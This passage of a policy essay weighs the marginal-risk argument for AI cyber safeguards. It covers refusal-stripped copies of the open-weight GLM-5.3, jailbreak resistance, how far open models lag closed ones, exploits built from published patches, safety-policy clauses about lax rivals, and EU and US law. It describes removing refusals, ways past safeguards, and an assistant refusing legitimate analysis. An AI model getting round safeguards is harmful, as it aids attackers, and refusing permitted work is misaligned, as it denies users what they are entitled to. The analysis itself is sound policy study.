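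Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells a closed competitor to GLM-5.3 and benefits if customers and governments see open Chinese models as dangerous. It also chose the attacks and ran them on its own products. Resisting simple techniques is a fairly low standard, since researchers at Amazon had found a way past Claude Fable 5's safeguards in June. The comparison is also between a hosted service with several layers of protection and a model that has lost most of its own. It is therefore weak evidence of which company trains better refusals, but it fairly represents what an attacker faces.

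Irregular's tests partly support Anthropic's result, because the unaltered GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks. But those tasks may have looked like authorised testing, which Z.ai wanted to allow. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 less harshly, describing its performance on safeguards and security as "mixed".

Stronger refusal training would not have made much difference for long, since Abliteration had a version without the refusals on sale within days.

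### Can attackers use an open model?

A weaker open model can be worth more to a criminal than a stronger hosted one because no provider sees the requests, keeps a record or closes the account. The Substack writer joshuasaxe181906 argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that most criminal hacking isn't limited by any single task, so an AI agent that runs privately and helps with many tasks could change it deeply. One person could manage a team of agents through a whole break-in. For someone who fears being caught, q might be close to 1 even if the open model is several months behind.

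Price is not much of an obstacle either. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a full-length run of a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. On shorter tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, so an attacker who buys hardware would have different costs.

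Ease of use is still a reason to keep safeguards, because a public chatbot needs no setup and GLM-5.3 is too large for nearly all home computers. A teenager who wants to attack a school's network may give up after the chatbot on their phone refuses to help. But people can use hosted versions of altered models without special hardware, and free software now does much of the remaining work. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes public agent frameworks such as PentAGI, which link a model to hacking tools and guide it through each stage of an attack.

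The attackers in Anthropic's report ranged from state services to lone individuals. In most of the operations described, AI carried out or coordinated the attack rather than only answering questions. Anthropic can detect misuse of its own models much more easily than misuse of anyone else's. If most of these cases involved Claude, then many attackers still chose a strict provider's models after capable open ones appeared. This is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which had been out for only a few weeks, and attackers who have moved to private models wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records.

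### Do refusals burden only honest users?

Honest users, like attackers, can switch to a more permissive model. When Claude refused to help Hugging Face analyse an attack, the company ran GLM-5.2 and finished the work within hours. If switching is that easy, strict safeguards do little harm to honest users and mainly hurt the provider, which loses customers. If switching is hard, the safeguards burden honest users more, but they also hinder more attackers. The marginal-risk argument is strongest when attackers can switch easily and honest users can't.

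Strict safeguards can hinder legitimate users more than criminals when a rival has none. A bank may forbid its staff to use Chinese models or to send its code to an unfamiliar host, while a criminal is not bound by such rules. Trusted access is a better solution for the bank than looser limits for everyone, as long as vetting is quick.

Vetting works less well for people without a large organisation behind them. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai made this point when it launched GLM-5.3, arguing that advanced cyber-defence tools should be available to smaller security teams and open-source developers rather than controlled by a few closed providers. A volunteer who maintains a widely used program may need such a tool as much as a bank does but be less likely to get through an application process.

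### How long do strict safeguards buy?

Strict safeguards provide a delay roughly as long as open-weight models take to catch up, and several groups have measured that lag. In the first of two kinds of test, AISI gave models 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each. The tasks ranged from ones a technically minded beginner could solve to ones that need an expert. GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier at every level of difficulty.

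In the second kind of test, the model has to attack a simulated network from start to finish. One such attack has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI puts less weight on these results because it has fewer such networks, and they lack the active defenders that a well-protected company would have.

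Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the most recent figure, a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general capability since January 2026.

| Source | What it compared | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Short hacking tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 5 months |
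| AISI | Simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| CAISI | Overall capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI | Hacking | Leading open models | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Overall capability | Leading open models | 4 months on average |

CAISI's results suggest that open models lag less in hacking than in general ability, while Epoch AI's suggest the opposite, so it is unclear whether dangerous skills spread faster than others. The trend is also uncertain. AISI found that the gap had narrowed from 6–10 months in 2025 to 4–7 months by mid-2026. Epoch AI's later figure is slightly larger, but this doesn't show that the gap widened again, because the methods differ. AISI also warned that its result couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

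Going by Epoch AI's figure, open-weight models should gain an ability six or seven months after it first appears in a closed model. The safeguards on a public model protect for less time than that if the company gave the model to selected partners first. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 28 August. If GLM-5.3 had fully matched Mythos Preview, restricted access and safeguards together would have given less than five months of protection, with Fable 5's safeguards accounting for only the last 80 days. The true period is probably longer, because GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits but may not be as good at it as Mythos Preview.

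The delay also restarts with each new model. By continuing to improve its models, a strict firm can keep attackers who rely on open models about half a year behind, as long as the gap lasts and its safeguards hold.

### What defenders can do with the time

A closed model's half-year lead over open models is useful only if defenders use it to fix vulnerabilities. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Finding a flaw protects no one until the developer fixes it and users install the fix. Suppose partners find a flaw one month after a closed model appears, the developer ships a fix in the third month, and an equally capable open model arrives in the sixth. Customers who have updated by then are safe, but a hospital that doesn't update until the tenth month is exposed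 for four months.

Fixes can also help attackers. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they send the update to users, and anyone can study the change to work out what was wrong. In a report of 29 October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the update. It did so for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each, and the exploits needed only one click from the victim. Unless developers shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, they will lose some of what they gain from strict safeguards.

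The patching argument also requires defenders to have the better model during the delay. If the safeguards block defenders as well as attackers, nobody uses the head start. Strict limits for the public therefore work best when combined with broad access for trusted users.

### Outside cybersecurity

AISI cautions that its results don't cover open models' other capabilities, so a short gap in hacking is a poor reason to relax limits on biology. A successful biological attack could do far more damage than a cyberattack, and few honest users need the most dangerous answers, so even a small reduction in risk could justify strict safeguards there. But defenders can't patch the human immune system as they can software, so a half-year delay would help them less, and its main benefit would be the lower risk during that time.

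The marginal-risk argument is much stronger for political speech than for sexual images of real people. A person who wants a rude poem about a president can write one or ask another chatbot, so a refusal prevents almost nothing. Grok's instant publication of sexual images of real people showed that the availability of such images elsewhere matters less than it seems.

### The firms' own rules about lax rivals

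The largest companies have written the marginal-risk argument into their safety policies. These policies set out which safeguards a model needs once it can contribute to severe harms such as biological weapons and large-scale cyberattacks.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering them wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

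The last condition would do little to constrain OpenAI if the rival model were GLM-5.3. If simple techniques get past a rival's safeguards most of the time, OpenAI could weaken its own a great deal and still be the stricter of the two. The decision would then depend almost entirely on OpenAI's judgement of the overall risk. That judgement should account for how many attackers can actually use the rival's model (a in the earlier formula) and how far behind the model is (q).

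Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once had a similar clause, under which the company might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed the same danger threshold without equivalent protection. It would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. The February 2026 revision went further by dropping Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if its safeguards weren't ready. It also separated what the company would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic reasoned that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful will set the pace. But this argument is about developing models and doesn't by itself justify making them refuse fewer requests.

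The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework treats some of its measures as recommendations for the industry. The company reasoned that these measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them, so whether it adopts them itself depends partly on what others do. Unlike OpenAI's clause, this wording doesn't require Google to keep its safeguards stricter than those of the laxest developer.

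OpenAI and Anthropic mainly cited user feedback to explain the best-known relaxations of safeguards in 2026, which were in GPT-5.6-Cyber and Fable 5.1. Neither company said it was invoking a clause about rivals.

Anthropic doesn't need an emergency clause to take rivals into account, because marginal risk is already part of its everyday rules for Fable. It can loosen those rules gradually as rivals improve, without a formal announcement, and this could change what the public can get from Claude more than any emergency clause would.

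### Common floors

A rule that binds every provider would weaken the marginal-risk argument, because no firm could point to a lawful rival that allows more. Existing laws only partly do this.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a common standard for safeguards. Developers of general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk" must assess and reduce that risk, test their models against attack and report serious incidents. The law presumes such a risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that level. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some paperwork, but not from these duties if their model poses a systemic risk. The law applies to foreign companies that offer a model in the EU, so it could cover Z.ai. It doesn't set a single refusal threshold, because it leaves developers some room to decide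 which safeguards are sufficient.

Firms that alter models are harder to regulate. Under guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on the developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing the refusals from GLM-5.3 takes far less than that. A firm can therefore make a model much more dangerous without falling under the rules for developers.

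No US federal policy required particular safeguards when Abliteration launched its version of GLM-5.3. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report critical incidents. The law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, whether or not the weights are open. But each company writes its own framework, so the standard it must legally meet could include a clause that allows weaker safeguards when rivals are lax.

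Both laws use training compute as a rough measure of danger. Even a model that is very good at hacking can fall below the threshold if its developer trained it efficiently, and a firm like Abliteration doesn't need to train a model at all.

Europe's new ban on tools that "nudify" people in photos takes another approach and forbids a particular use, whatever the size of the model. A similar rule for hacking would be harder to write, because a working exploit can also show defenders that a repair has failed. Lawmakers could instead require any company that hosts a highly capable model to check its customers and watch for abuse. That would cover OpenAI, Anthropic and Abliteration, even when the model is an altered copy of someone else's, but not a person who runs the same copy on a private server.
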